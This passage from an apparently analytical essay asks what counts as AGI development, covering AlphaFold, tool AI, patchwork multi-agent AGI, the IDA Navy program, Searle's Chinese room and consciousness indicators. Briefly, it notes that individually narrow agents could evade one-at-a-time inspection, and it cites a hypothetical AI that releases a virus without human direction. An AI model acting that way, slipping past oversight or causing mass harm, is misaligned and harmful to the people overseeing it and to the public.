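Fitzgerald and colleagues borrow Goertzel's description of the AGI research community as a "fuzzy set", in which each item has a degree of membership between 0 and 1 instead of being simply in or out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI scores 1, Google Brain 0.4 and the library for dates and times 0. Counting the projects then requires a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.5 excludes Google Brain, while 0.3 includes it along with all the other deep learning groups with similar scores. The total of 72 therefore depends on the cut-off as well as on the projects,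 so they describe their results as "one take" on the field.

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied how scientists choose such cut-offs. In 1983 he introduced the term "boundary-work" for the way they describe science to set it apart from other activities. One of his examples is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed that science was practical and could be tested by experiment when he argued with clergymen. When he compared scientists with engineers, who were more obviously practical, he described science as the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake. Both descriptions were partly true. Gieryn found that scientists do this to extend their authority, to shut out rivals or to keep outsiders from controlling their work.

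After a 2006 workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, AGI researchers similarly started an annual conference in 2008 and a journal in 2009, and registered the AGI Society in 2011. Goertzel chairs the society and Pei Wang edits the journal. These institutions gave researchers a place to publish work that had little to do with the narrower problems most of the field was working on. They also supported the researchers' claim to be the ones still pursuing AI's original goal, which is roughly what Bryson resented about the name.

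People outside the AGI field also helped to separate it from other AI work. Fitzgerald and colleagues mention that the Obama White House sponsored a series of AI events that avoided the topic of AGI. Bloomberg's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) describes AGI as something people once considered a "fringe idea". A Google Brain researcher in 2017 had little to gain by calling a translation system a step towards AGI, and doing so might have hurt their reputation. People's stated aims therefore depended partly on which group they wanted to belong to.

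The search procedure carried this boundary into the survey. The surveyors read the AGI journal and the AGI conference proceedings from cover to cover, but did not do the same for the proceedings of the much larger machine learning conferences, such as the one where the transformer paper appeared. Goertzel and Marek Rosa, who both led projects on the list, commented on drafts, and Rosa also suggested projects. Wang's project NARS and his research assistant's variation on it both have entries. This is not improper, because insiders are most likely to know about obscure projects, but it makes projects inside the community much easier to find than projects outside it.

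None of this shows that the boundary was arbitrary, since it could suit the people who drew it and still mark a real difference. Deep Blue was narrower than anything the AGI Society hoped to build. The community wasn't closed to deep learning either. Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's pioneers, gave a keynote about it at the AGI conference in 2014. The surveyors also sometimes overruled the community. A paper on Xapagy, a program that reasons about stories, won a prize for the best AGI idea in 2014, but the surveyors left the program out because it was inactive and, in their view, "ultimately narrow AI".

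### Later lists

The institute doesn't seem to have published a third survey, and later lists by other people are much shorter. Aguirre's *Who's Involved?* uses almost the same rule, listing companies that have explicitly said they intend to build AGI or superintelligence, either in public or in reply to a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic is on the list, although Aguirre notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term "AGI". Whoever applies the rule has to decide which other phrases mean the same thing as "AGI".

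The rule also gives different results now because the term's reputation has changed. Bloomberg calls AGI a "rallying cry" that guides the leading laboratories' marketing as well as their research. A serious group might have avoided the term in 2017, while a company with modest plans might use it to attract investors in 2025. The number of self-declared AGI projects could therefore rise steeply without any change in the technology.

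In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) work backward from the AI products that now dominate the market to the decisions that led to them, tracing the histories of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft. They look for small choices that had large effects and for dead ends that show what else might have happened. They don't accept the companies' own definitions of AGI, which they call "political instruments" because the wording draws attention to some abilities and helps to justify a business model.

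A history of this sort can include the transformer, whatever its inventors intended. But it is built around five successful companies, so it can include a project like NARS only as an approach they did not take, even if that approach turns out to matter later. No one could have used this method to list AGI projects in 2017, because the products it starts from did not exist yet.

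## AlphaFold and other specialised systems that already help people

The surveys listed DeepMind as an AGI project because the company said it wanted to build AGI. But DeepMind has also made products that look nothing like AGI, such as AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Millions of researchers have used it, and hardly anyone thinks it has phenomenal consciousness (that there is something it is like to be AlphaFold). Many people would therefore call it a helpful tool and see no connection with AGI.

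AlphaFold's lack of consciousness doesn't rule it out as a step towards AGI, because an AGI might not be conscious either. Gubrud's 1997 definition allowed for an AGI that was not conscious. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, writes in *At the threshold*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), that sentience is not clearly required even for a system as independent, versatile and capable as a person.

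### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, and it matters when designing a drug that has to attach to the protein. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reported that around 100,000 proteins had a known structure, compared with billions whose amino acid sequence was known. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) found that experiments had covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins.

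AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, takes the amino acid sequence of one protein as input. Standard software then searches databases for related proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences. The aligned sequences contain clues about the protein's shape. Suppose the 20th and 75th amino acids touch when the chain is folded. A mutation that makes one of them bigger may ruin the protein unless the other becomes smaller, so the two positions tend to change together across many species, even though they are far apart along the chain.

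The network works on two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the chain. The other has an entry for every pair of positions, which comes to represent how the two are placed relative to each other in space. Forty-eight successive blocks of layers update both tables, using information from each to update the other.

The designers also built some geometry into the network. If position A is 5 ångströms from B (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and B is 6 from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 apart. So when the network updates its entry for A and C, it uses the entries for A and B and for B and C, the other two sides of the triangle.

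A second part of the network turns the tables into a structure. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece that can move and turn freely, starts with all the pieces at the same point and shifts them step by step. The result then goes back through the whole network several times to be refined. The final output gives a position for every atom except hydrogen, plus a score for each amino acid that estimates how reliable the prediction is there. For a chain of 384 amino acids, the network takes about a minute on one graphics chip.

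AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures by training on ones that experimenters had published. DeepMind also used a trained version to predict about 350,000 more, kept the predictions with high confidence scores, and trained the final network on a mixture of these and the published structures.

### Accuracy and use

Every two years, a competition called CASP tests such programs on proteins whose structures experimenters have worked out but not yet released. AlphaFold 2 entered the fourteenth, CASP14, in 2020. The main measure of error was

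√((d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N),

where each d is the distance between the predicted and the actual position of one atom in the backbone of the chain, leaving out the worst-fitting 5%. According to Jumper and colleagues, AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms and the next best method's was 2.8. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

AlphaFold 2 was much less accurate for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare, and for proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, said in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Randolph, 2026) that a "whole string" of related problems is still not fully solved. For example, many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and researchers struggle to predict which shapes.

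The *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, from Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), offered over 260 million free predictions of protein structures in September 2026. The first predictions were of single proteins, and during 2026 the database also gained almost two million predictions of proteins joined together, according to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*.

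By November 2025, over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries had used the database, including over a million in low- and middle-income countries, according to Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues in *AlphaFold* (2025), DeepMind's own account of the program's first five years. AlphaFold helped to reveal the structure of the central protein in "bad cholesterol", a structure that designers of heart drugs had wanted for decades. Hassabis and colleagues also cite an outside analysis in which researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Some of that difference may be because the most productive laboratories adopted it first, but it suggests that AlphaFold hasn't put experimenters out of work.

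DeepMind has since built other specialised systems. In October 2026 Google offered European scientists access to four of them, along with the latest AlphaFold, according to Qubit's *A Google európai kutatóknak is elérhetővé teszi a legfejlettebb tudományos AI-modelljeit* (2026). WeatherNext forecasts the weather, AlphaGenome predicts how differences in DNA affect genes, AlphaEarth Foundations maps the planet from satellite data, and AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms.

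### The company's aim and the project's aim

DeepMind's founders wanted to build a general AI and then use it to solve scientific problems. AlphaFold solved one before general AI had been built. Without mentioning AGI, Hassabis and colleagues present AlphaFold as proof that AI can advance science and as a template for doing so in other fields.

Moult says DeepMind chose the problem because the company could show cleanly whether it had succeeded, "not only show the world but genuinely show themselves". If he is right, the project had a second purpose, to find out how good DeepMind's methods were. Any AI company would want to know that, whether or not it wanted to build AGI.

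Whether AlphaFold counts as AGI development therefore depends on whether we look at the company's aim or the project's. If the company's aim decides, DeepMind's weather model is also AGI development, while an identical model from a university is not. Judging by the project's own goal is more sensible and excludes AlphaFold, but it also excludes the translation research that produced the transformer.

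DeepMind has brought the two aims closer together. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* cited a Financial Times report that the company had broken up the AlphaFold team and moved many of its members to other work, including projects based on Gemini, Google's large language model. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, said that its strategy for nine years had been to give every project a concrete goal, but that this had "evolved". DeepMind is now also building Gemini-based systems to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work. A protein project started under the new strategy could easily be part of the company's AGI work, even if biologists found it no more useful than AlphaFold.

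### What AlphaFold borrowed and what it gave back

AlphaFold has enough in common with LLMs to confuse people. AlphaFold 2 isn't an LLM, since it was not trained on text and can't produce a sentence, but Semafor's *Google’s biology tool ‘revolutionized science’* (2025) called it one.

AlphaFold did borrow two important methods from language models. The first is attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, in which the network calculates how much information each item should take from every other item. In an LLM, this lets the network use an earlier noun to interpret the word "it". In AlphaFold, it lets the network relate amino acids that are far apart along the chain but may be close in space.

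The second method comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in words hidden from a text. DeepMind hid or altered some of the amino acids in the lined-up sequences and trained AlphaFold to restore them. This taught the network which positions tend to change together, without anyone writing a formula for it.

It is harder to find techniques that LLMs took from AlphaFold. The most original parts of AlphaFold 2 are the triangle updates and a form of attention designed for objects in three-dimensional space. Words in a sentence have no such positions, and the published designs of well-known LLMs use neither technique. The design of AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also drew on image generators. Judged by what later developers reused, AlphaFold has so far been a step towards other biology programs rather than towards LLMs.

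The answer also depends on how broadly we describe the method. AlphaFold and GPT-3 are both deep learning systems that use attention and learn partly by predicting missing pieces of their data. If that is enough to make them the same kind of technology, and LLMs are the kind that leads to AGI, then AlphaFold is too. But this description also covers many programs for sorting photographs or recognising speech. A narrower description, such as "a network trained on general text to do any task a user can describe", excludes AlphaFold. To choose between these descriptions, we would have to know which features of LLMs matter for reaching AGI, if any do.

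### Money, people and agents

AlphaFold could also have brought AGI closer indirectly, as graphics chips have, without resembling it. It earned Hassabis and Jumper a Lasker Award in 2023 and half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and this prestige may have helped DeepMind recruit people and keep the support of Google's parent, Alphabet. AlphaFold also led to Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet drug discovery company that has partnerships with Novartis and Eli Lilly. But Google's advertising has surely paid for far more AI research than AlphaFold has.

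The movement of people is a more direct link. The Decoder reports that early in 2026 Jumper and his colleague Jonas Adler joined a Google team working to improve its AI's ability to write code, and that both were then to move to Anthropic with a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are competing to build agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. If working on AlphaFold trained people who later speed up that work, then AlphaFold contributed to it, as did the universities that taught them.

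Agents could also use AlphaFold as a tool. In September 2026, EMBL-EBI announced in *InterPro 110.0 and InterProScan 6* that InterPro, a separate database for classifying proteins, now works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI systems to outside software. An agent with access to AlphaFold could answer questions about a protein's shape that it would otherwise get wrong. This would make the agent more capable, as a pocket calculator does, but AlphaFold would be doing the same thing it does for a biologist.

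Unlike AlphaFold, AlphaEvolve is built on an LLM, Gemini, which proposes changes to a program while other software tests them and keeps the best. DeepMind reported in 2025 that one of AlphaEvolve's discoveries had cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. If LLMs lead to AGI, AlphaEvolve therefore has a much better claim than AlphaFold to be part of the route. Google nevertheless offers the two to scientists in the same package. "Specialised AI for science" describes what customers use a system for, so it can cover very different technologies.

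### Tool AI as an alternative

Some writers think people should build systems like AlphaFold instead of AGI. They often call such systems "tool AI". Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained the idea in 2012 with the example of Google Maps. It works out a good route and displays it, and the user decides whether to follow it, whereas an agent would work out the route and start driving.

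Aguirre offers a more exact version, suggesting that A-G-I be read as "autonomous general intelligence". He argues that power and risk are greatest when high autonomy, generality and intelligence are combined, as they have been only in humans so far, and that we should build systems that lack at least one of the three. AlphaFold lacks autonomy and generality. It is very good at its task, but it covers only a tiny range of tasks and does nothing until somebody gives it a sequence.

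By this standard, an LLM that only answers questions can also be a tool, because it is general and fairly intelligent but not very autonomous. Aguirre describes the general AI of recent years as tool-like. His distinction therefore doesn't separate specialised systems from LLMs. A company could move an existing LLM out of the tool category by making it more autonomous, with hardly any change to the underlying network.

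Whether tools are a real alternative to AGI depends partly on how many of its expected benefits they could deliver. AlphaFold is good evidence that they can deliver some. It did not need to plan, hold a conversation or know anything outside biology to solve a problem that had been open for fifty years. But protein folding suited this approach unusually well. It had a clear measure of success, which is why DeepMind picked it, and, as Rothman (2023) points out in *Starting at Go*, AlphaFold was built on decades of experimental work on protein structures. Running a school or negotiating a treaty has neither advantage, so AlphaFold's success is weak evidence that tools could handle tasks like those.

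Tools may also not stay tools. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that people would turn them into agents because they usually want a job done, not just advice on how to do it, and because a system that can act and see the results can learn more. Aguirre agrees that companies are moving in this direction, which is why he wants rules to stop them. DeepMind's reorganisation fits this pattern, since it moved some of the people who had made AlphaFold, one of the most admired tools in science, to general models.

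That gives some support to both sides. If the same people and computers can go to either specialised tools or general agents, the two are alternatives, as the tool AI writers say. But people who build a specialised tool can later use what they learned on an AGI project. Whether tools are an alternative to AGI therefore depends on what a company or society chooses to build next, and we can't tell from AlphaFold's design what its builders will choose.

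### The AI effect

People often stop calling something AI once it works well. AI researchers have complained about this for decades, and it is known as the AI effect. One example is A*, a method for finding the shortest path that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute developed for a mobile robot named Shakey and published in 1968. Versions of A* now find routes in video games and navigation software, but few of the people who use them would say they are using AI. Aguirre remarks that people use a lot more AI than they probably think, in speech recognition, image processing and news feeds.

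Part of the explanation is familiarity, and part is that a method seems less like intelligence once we know how it works, as happened with chess after Deep Blue. AlphaFold is still called AI, perhaps because DeepMind has good reason to keep calling it that. WeatherNext may lose the label sooner, since most people who benefit from it will only ever see a weather forecast.

Whether a system is a step towards AGI doesn't depend on whether people still call it AI. Under the AI effect, people come to see whatever works as ordinary software and use "AI" only for what is still mysterious or alarming, which makes it easy to believe that useful systems and AGI are unrelated. A* didn't change when people stopped calling it AI, so if it was a step towards general intelligence in 1968, it still is. Its success in navigation software doesn't make it one if it wasn't already.

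We can't tell from a system's usefulness whether it leads to AGI. TD-Gammon and Deep Blue both had little practical use, but only TD-Gammon learned in a way related to how today's reasoning models learn. The transformer and AlphaFold are both very useful, but LLM builders use the transformer and have taken little from AlphaFold.

The case for exempting AlphaFold from restrictions on AGI development has to rest on what it can't do rather than the good it does, because LLMs do good as well. The same is true of the exceptions that some proposed laws make for specialised models.

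### Many specialised systems working together

So far, AlphaFold has looked safely narrow because it can do only one thing. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that enough such systems could together do everything people expect from an AGI, without a single machine that has goals of its own. In this approach, which he called "comprehensive AI services", each service would do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources.

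Such a collection could also grow, because one of its services would build new services when a customer needed something that no existing service offered. The collection could then learn new tasks even if no single member could, so it might satisfy a definition of intelligence that emphasises learning, like Chollet's.

Since 2019 the market has moved partly away from the specialised systems Drexler described. A single LLM can now translate, summarise and write code, which once took separate programs. But two recent papers argue that many specialised systems may still prevail eventually.

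Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, criticise giant models for their energy use and for what they see as weak reasoning outside mathematics and coding. They propose "societies" of small language models, each expert in one field and trained on material generated from an explicit map of that field's concepts. To evaluate a new medicine, for example, a coordinating model would send one part of the question to a biochemistry model and another to a legal model, then combine the answers. As experts were added, the society would approach the breadth of AGI and make a single general model "redundant".

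Nobody has yet built a society nearly that broad. The plan also depends heavily on the coordinating model, which would need much of the generality that the experts lack. To split up any question a user might ask, it has to identify roughly what the question involves, select the relevant experts and check whether their answers fit together. Since the experts are themselves language models, this "alternative trajectory" uses much the same kind of technology as the one it would replace.

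*Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), suggests that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI, without anyone planning the whole system. Its main argument is that the most capable model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses will buy cheaper specialist agents, and that standards such as MCP make it easier for these agents to work together. In the paper's example, an agent writing a financial report asks a second agent to find the company's filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write and run code that analyses them, then combines the results.

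Long chains like this are fragile. Aguirre points out that a task with 20 steps needs each step to be about 97% reliable to succeed half the time (0.97²⁰ is about 0.54). The calculation assumes nobody catches the errors. A network of agents would need good ways of checking its work before its abilities approached the combined abilities of its members.

Tomašev and colleagues propose to recognise a patchwork AGI by the tasks that a network routinely solves and no member can solve alone. In set notation, if C is everything the network can do and A₁ to Aₙ are what the individual agents can do, the interesting set is

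C \ (A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ),

and the network counts as an AGI once this set covers enough kinds of thinking. Taken literally, the test has an odd result. Imagine a network with a separate specialist for every job in the economy and a program that passes each job to the right one. It could replace every worker, which would satisfy OpenAI's charter easily, but the set would be empty because some member could do each job alone. The test detects cooperation, and an economic definition of AGI doesn't require any.

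Systems that include people are even harder to classify. A hospital with AlphaFold, an LLM and a thousand staff can do a very wide range of cognitive tasks, but only because of the staff. Tomašev and colleagues say that a network that includes people could still be a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, as long as the people do only narrow or physical jobs and the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work.

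The same problem came up in 2022, when the Future Fund, a charitable fund, offered prizes for arguments that would change its forecasts about AGI. It counted AGI as developed if cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or if any AI systems transformed the world as profoundly. A reader asked about a company that brings about such a transformation using both people and many AI technologies. He thought it should count only if the AI parts together were as general as a single AGI, but feared that the definition would count it anyway. He also asked about somebody who uses AI to design a virus that wipes out humanity. The Fund did not settle the question about the company. It replied that the virus would not count, though it probably would if the AI had formed the intention and released the virus without human direction.

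The reader's answer seems right under any definition based only on what a finished system can do, because such definitions don't limit how many programs the system may contain. The company's collection of tools is an AGI if software can choose and connect them for most of the tasks that people can do, even if every tool is as narrow as AlphaFold. If the work stops when people aren't there to choose and connect the tools, the company has a good set of tools but not an AGI.

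An inspector who examines AI systems one at a time would have trouble detecting this. Each specialist would pass as narrow, and its makers could truthfully say they had no plans to build AGI. Tomašev and colleagues think the change could come suddenly, when somebody adds a better program for dividing work among existing agents.

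## IDA, a Navy assignment program modelled on consciousness

AlphaFold wasn't designed to be conscious, but around 2000 Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, led a group that based a program for the US Navy on a theory of human consciousness. The program, IDA (Intelligent Distribution Agent), matched sailors to new posts, a task about as narrow as predicting the shapes of proteins. IDA is a good test of the idea that consciousness separates AGI from ordinary software, so a system nobody takes to be conscious can't be on the way to AGI.

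### The job

Sailors in the US Navy change posts every few years. The Navy employs people called detailers to find each sailor's next post. A detailer exchanges messages with the sailor, looks up their record, checks which posts are vacant and what the rules allow, and tries to agree on a post that suits both the sailor and the Navy.

Franklin wanted to automate the whole exchange, with sailors emailing IDA in ordinary English and IDA replying the same way. In *"Conscious" Software Agents*, he describes IDA as a kind of employment agent and expects the same technology to automate many other jobs that consist of handling information for clients.

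### Global workspace theory

IDA's design came from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. Most of what the brain does is unconscious, including parsing sentences, recognising faces and keeping balance. According to the theory, separate specialised processors do this work in parallel and compete to put information into a small shared "workspace". The workspace then broadcasts that information to all the other processors at once. This broadcast makes the information conscious and allows processors that normally work alone to combine on an unfamiliar problem.

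Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who worked out how neurons could implement the theory, describe some of the evidence for it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). When someone consciously sees a faint image, activity spreads suddenly across much of the brain after about a quarter of a second. If the image is too faint to notice, a smaller wave of activity dies away in the specialised circuits. The theory also holds that the workspace has little room, which explains why people busy with one task can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk past.

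### One cycle of IDA

IDA's specialists were codelets, small pieces of code that each did one simple thing. The program repeated a cycle that Franklin and Baars described in nine steps. Suppose a sailor writes that her tour ends in June and she would like to go to Norfolk, Virginia.

1. Perception codelets search the email for things they can recognise, such as a date or the name of a base, and activate the matching concepts in a network.
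2. The result, roughly "this sailor requests Norfolk", goes into a short-term store.
3. The contents of the store call up related memories, such as earlier messages from the same sailor.
4. Attention codelets, each looking out for one sort of situation, gather the relevant items into groups. The groups compete, and the most active one wins.
5. IDA broadcasts the winning group to all the codelets.
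6. Codelets that can do something with the information respond. One of them might be able to look up the sailor's record.
7. Their response activates a goal, such as finding her a post, and fills in details like her name.
8. IDA selects one action from those that would serve its active goals.
9. It carries out the action, for instance by querying the personnel database, and the cycle begins again with the result.

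Franklin and Baars supposed that people go through a similar cycle several times a second. IDA needed many cycles to answer one email because each cycle did little.

To compare vacant posts, IDA used a formula. Some rules were absolute, such as a requirement for a particular rank, and a post that broke one scored zero. Otherwise the score was a weighted sum,

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_nf_n,

where each f measured how well the post did on one consideration, from 0 to 1, and each w was its importance. With invented numbers, suppose location has a weight of 0.5, moving costs 0.3 and timing 0.2. A post in Norfolk that rates 1, 0.4 and 0.9 on these scores 0.80. One in San Diego that rates 0.2, 0.9 and 1 scores 0.57.

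IDA then worked out a timetable for the best posts, including leave, travel and any training, to check that the sailor could arrive when the Navy needed her. It made the final choice by a procedure that Franklin took from the psychologist William James. One codelet proposed a post by bringing it into the workspace. Another could object, and a third could propose something else. If no codelet objected before a timer ran out, IDA offered the sailor that post. Franklin was referring to this procedure when he wrote that IDA could deliberate much as people do and make voluntary choices.

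### Did the Navy use it?

*Understanding Consciousness & The Brain* describes IDA as a model of cognition that Franklin's group implemented as a software agent. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of IDA's choices with those that detailers made for the same sailors, so it is hard to say how well IDA did the job.

The evidence that IDA entered service is also thin. The Kurzweil Library's *Picking our brains* (2010), a few lines based on a New Scientist article, says that IDA "assigns sailors in the US navy to new jobs". Franklin described this as work IDA was going to do. DefenseScoop's *Navy looking to expand AI-enabled pilot for talent management* (2026) reports that a senior Navy official said in April 2026 that the Navy had "up to this point" been placing its more than 200,000 enlisted sailors manually. If IDA ever assigned real sailors, it did not replace the detailers for long.

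### Franklin's answer

When Franklin called IDA "conscious", he usually put the word in quotation marks to show he meant only that the program implemented global workspace theory. In 2003 he published a paper on whether IDA was conscious in any fuller sense, and his answer depended on distinguishing between two kinds of consciousness.

A system has functional consciousness if it does what consciousness does in people, such as selecting important information and making it available for planning, memory and action. Franklin claimed that IDA was functionally conscious, but he saw no convincing case for claiming that it was phenomenally conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be IDA.

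The philosopher Ned Block drew a similar distinction in 1995. He used "access consciousness" for information that a creature can freely use to reason, control its actions and report what it perceives. He worried that scientists who asked people what they had seen were measuring access and calling it experience. Some researchers, including Dehaene and Naccache, reply that once we have explained access, nothing is left to explain.

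Dehaene and Naccache hold that a conscious machine must be able to make selected information available throughout the system and must monitor itself. Franklin designed IDA's broadcast to do the first. If Dehaene and Naccache are right, a very modest program might qualify as conscious. Someone who finds it absurd that software for filling Navy vacancies could be partly conscious has a reason to think the theory leaves something out.

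### From IDA to LIDA

Franklin's group went on to build LIDA, with the added L standing for "learning". IDA's designers had entered its knowledge of the Navy by hand. In LIDA, each broadcast also triggers learning, which lets the system recognise new things, remember events and act in new ways. Franklin presented LIDA as a general model of the mind and helped edit the proceedings of the first AGI conference in 2008. Fitzgerald and colleagues included LIDA in their 2020 list of active AGI projects.

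The global workspace was central to both programs, so it can't be what made one a narrow tool and the other an AGI project. The AGI project had a different aim and added learning. A workspace can only broadcast to the specialists a system has, and nearly all of IDA's dealt with assigning sailors. Functional consciousness of this kind is therefore not enough for generality.

IDA was a step towards LIDA, since the same group kept most of IDA's architecture. But LIDA has not become anything like an AGI, and the published designs of well-known LLMs show no obvious influence from either program.

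### Searle's Chinese room

Even if a workspace doesn't make a system general, someone could still insist that AGI requires a mind. In his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument for demanding more of a machine than good performance. He used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has other mental states, and "weak AI" for the claim that computers are useful for studying the mind. He didn't dispute the second claim.

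His target was a kind of program that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a program could answer "no" even though the story doesn't say so. Strong AI implied that such a program understood the story.

Searle asks us to imagine him locked in a room with a story and some questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. He also has rules, in English, for matching Chinese characters by their shapes and writing others in response. The rules are so good that people outside can't tell his answers from those of a native speaker. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

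According to the systems reply, the whole system understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of it, along with the rules, the paper and the stored characters. On this view, Searle is wrong to look for understanding in the man alone, just as it would be wrong to expect a single neuron to understand English.

Searle answers that the man could memorise all the rules, do the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

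This answer is not decisive. A man who has memorised the rules might have two sets of mental processes in one head, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, with neither able to tell what the other knows. Searle finds this absurd, but he can't rule it out on the grounds that the English speaker notices nothing, because we would expect that if there were two sets. Memorising rules detailed enough to hold any conversation in Chinese would also be far beyond human ability, so our intuitions about it may be unreliable.

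Even if Searle is right, his argument gives little support to making consciousness a condition for AGI. It is about understanding, though he later argued that understanding and consciousness are connected. More importantly, Searle assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker. If a similar room could keep accounts, design aircraft and learn new games as well as any person, he would deny that it had a mind, but it could still replace accountants. His argument therefore seems to allow for an AGI with no understanding.

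### Can ability depend on consciousness?

A better reason for the condition would be that machines can't acquire general abilities without consciousness. The *Book review* of *Machine Consciousness*, the 2003 collection in which Franklin's paper appeared, raises the question of whether AI will turn out to require artificial consciousness. Global workspace theory gives some grounds for thinking it will, since the broadcast is supposed to be what lets specialists work together on something new.

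However, this argument is about functional consciousness. It also doesn't require a separate condition in the definition of AGI. If general ability needs a workspace, every system that passes a good test of general ability will have one, so examiners needn't look for it.

The main argument against requiring consciousness is that people can define and test general competence without referring to it. OpenAI's charter and the rating schemes from Hendrycks's and Morris's teams don't require anyone to find out whether a system has experiences or what they are like.

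Adding phenomenal consciousness to the definition of AGI would also make it impossible to say with confidence whether an AGI existed. Harnad (2003), in *Can a machine be conscious?*, thinks a robot whose abilities were indistinguishable from a person's could probably feel, but nobody could ever be sure. Schwitzgebel, in *AI and Consciousness*, writes that experts do not know whether advanced AI will soon be conscious and that society "will not know" either. A company whose software had replaced most of its customers' staff could then deny having built an AGI, and nobody could prove it wrong.

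Consciousness may still matter a great deal to how people ought to treat a system, but that is a separate question from what the system can do or which technology led to it.

### Looking for indicators

An LLM learns from text by people, who say that they are conscious, while companies have reasons to make it say that it isn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* argues that these opposing biases make an LLM hard to believe whether it says it is conscious or not.

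Researchers can instead examine how a system works. *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* (Simon and Long, 2023) summarises a method developed by 19 researchers led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long. They derived indicators from leading scientific theories of consciousness. Each indicator is a property of information processing that a theory associates with consciousness. They then checked AI systems for 14 of these indicators. The more indicators a system has, the stronger the case that it is conscious.

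For global workspace theory, the indicators are roughly these:

- *Modules*: the system has several specialised parts that can work in parallel.
- *Bottleneck*: the parts share a workspace with limited room, so information has to compete to get in.
- *Broadcast*: every part receives what is in the workspace.
- *Selection*: what is in the workspace now affects what gets in next, so the system can work through a complex task in stages.

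The method's working assumption is that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. If consciousness needs living cells, as some philosophers and scientists believe, a system could have every indicator and still not be conscious.

Franklin set out to give IDA something like all four workspace properties, although its codelets were very simple modules. An LLM is harder to assess because nobody designed the way it organises information. The obvious candidate for a workspace is the residual stream, a long list of numbers that the layers of the network update in turn. In 2023 Simon and Long reported that it was not a global workspace.

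The latest version of the method appears in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), by Butlin, Long and 18 colleagues. They allow for indicators from future theories as well as existing ones, and use them to adjust their estimate of how likely a particular system is to be conscious. This is sensible given the uncertainty, but a probability that changes with each new theory would be a poor basis for defining AGI.

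### A workspace that nobody designed

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that training had produced something like a global workspace inside the company's LLM, Claude. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for the workspace in particular patterns of activity within the residual stream, rather than treating the whole stream as the workspace. These patterns dispose the model to say a certain word, now or later.

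To find them, they calculated how a tiny change to the numbers in the stream at one layer would affect the numbers at the final layer, which determine the model's next word. They averaged this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t).

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and t′ is the same position or a later one. A further step converts the effects into scores for each word in the model's vocabulary. Averaging matters because a pattern might lead to "spider" in one text by accident. If it does so across a wide range of texts, it probably represents something the model could report when asked. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these patterns the J-space, after the Jacobian, the name for a table of such effects.

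The researchers then tested what the patterns do. They asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China". The same change altered Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, so several processes were evidently using one shared representation.

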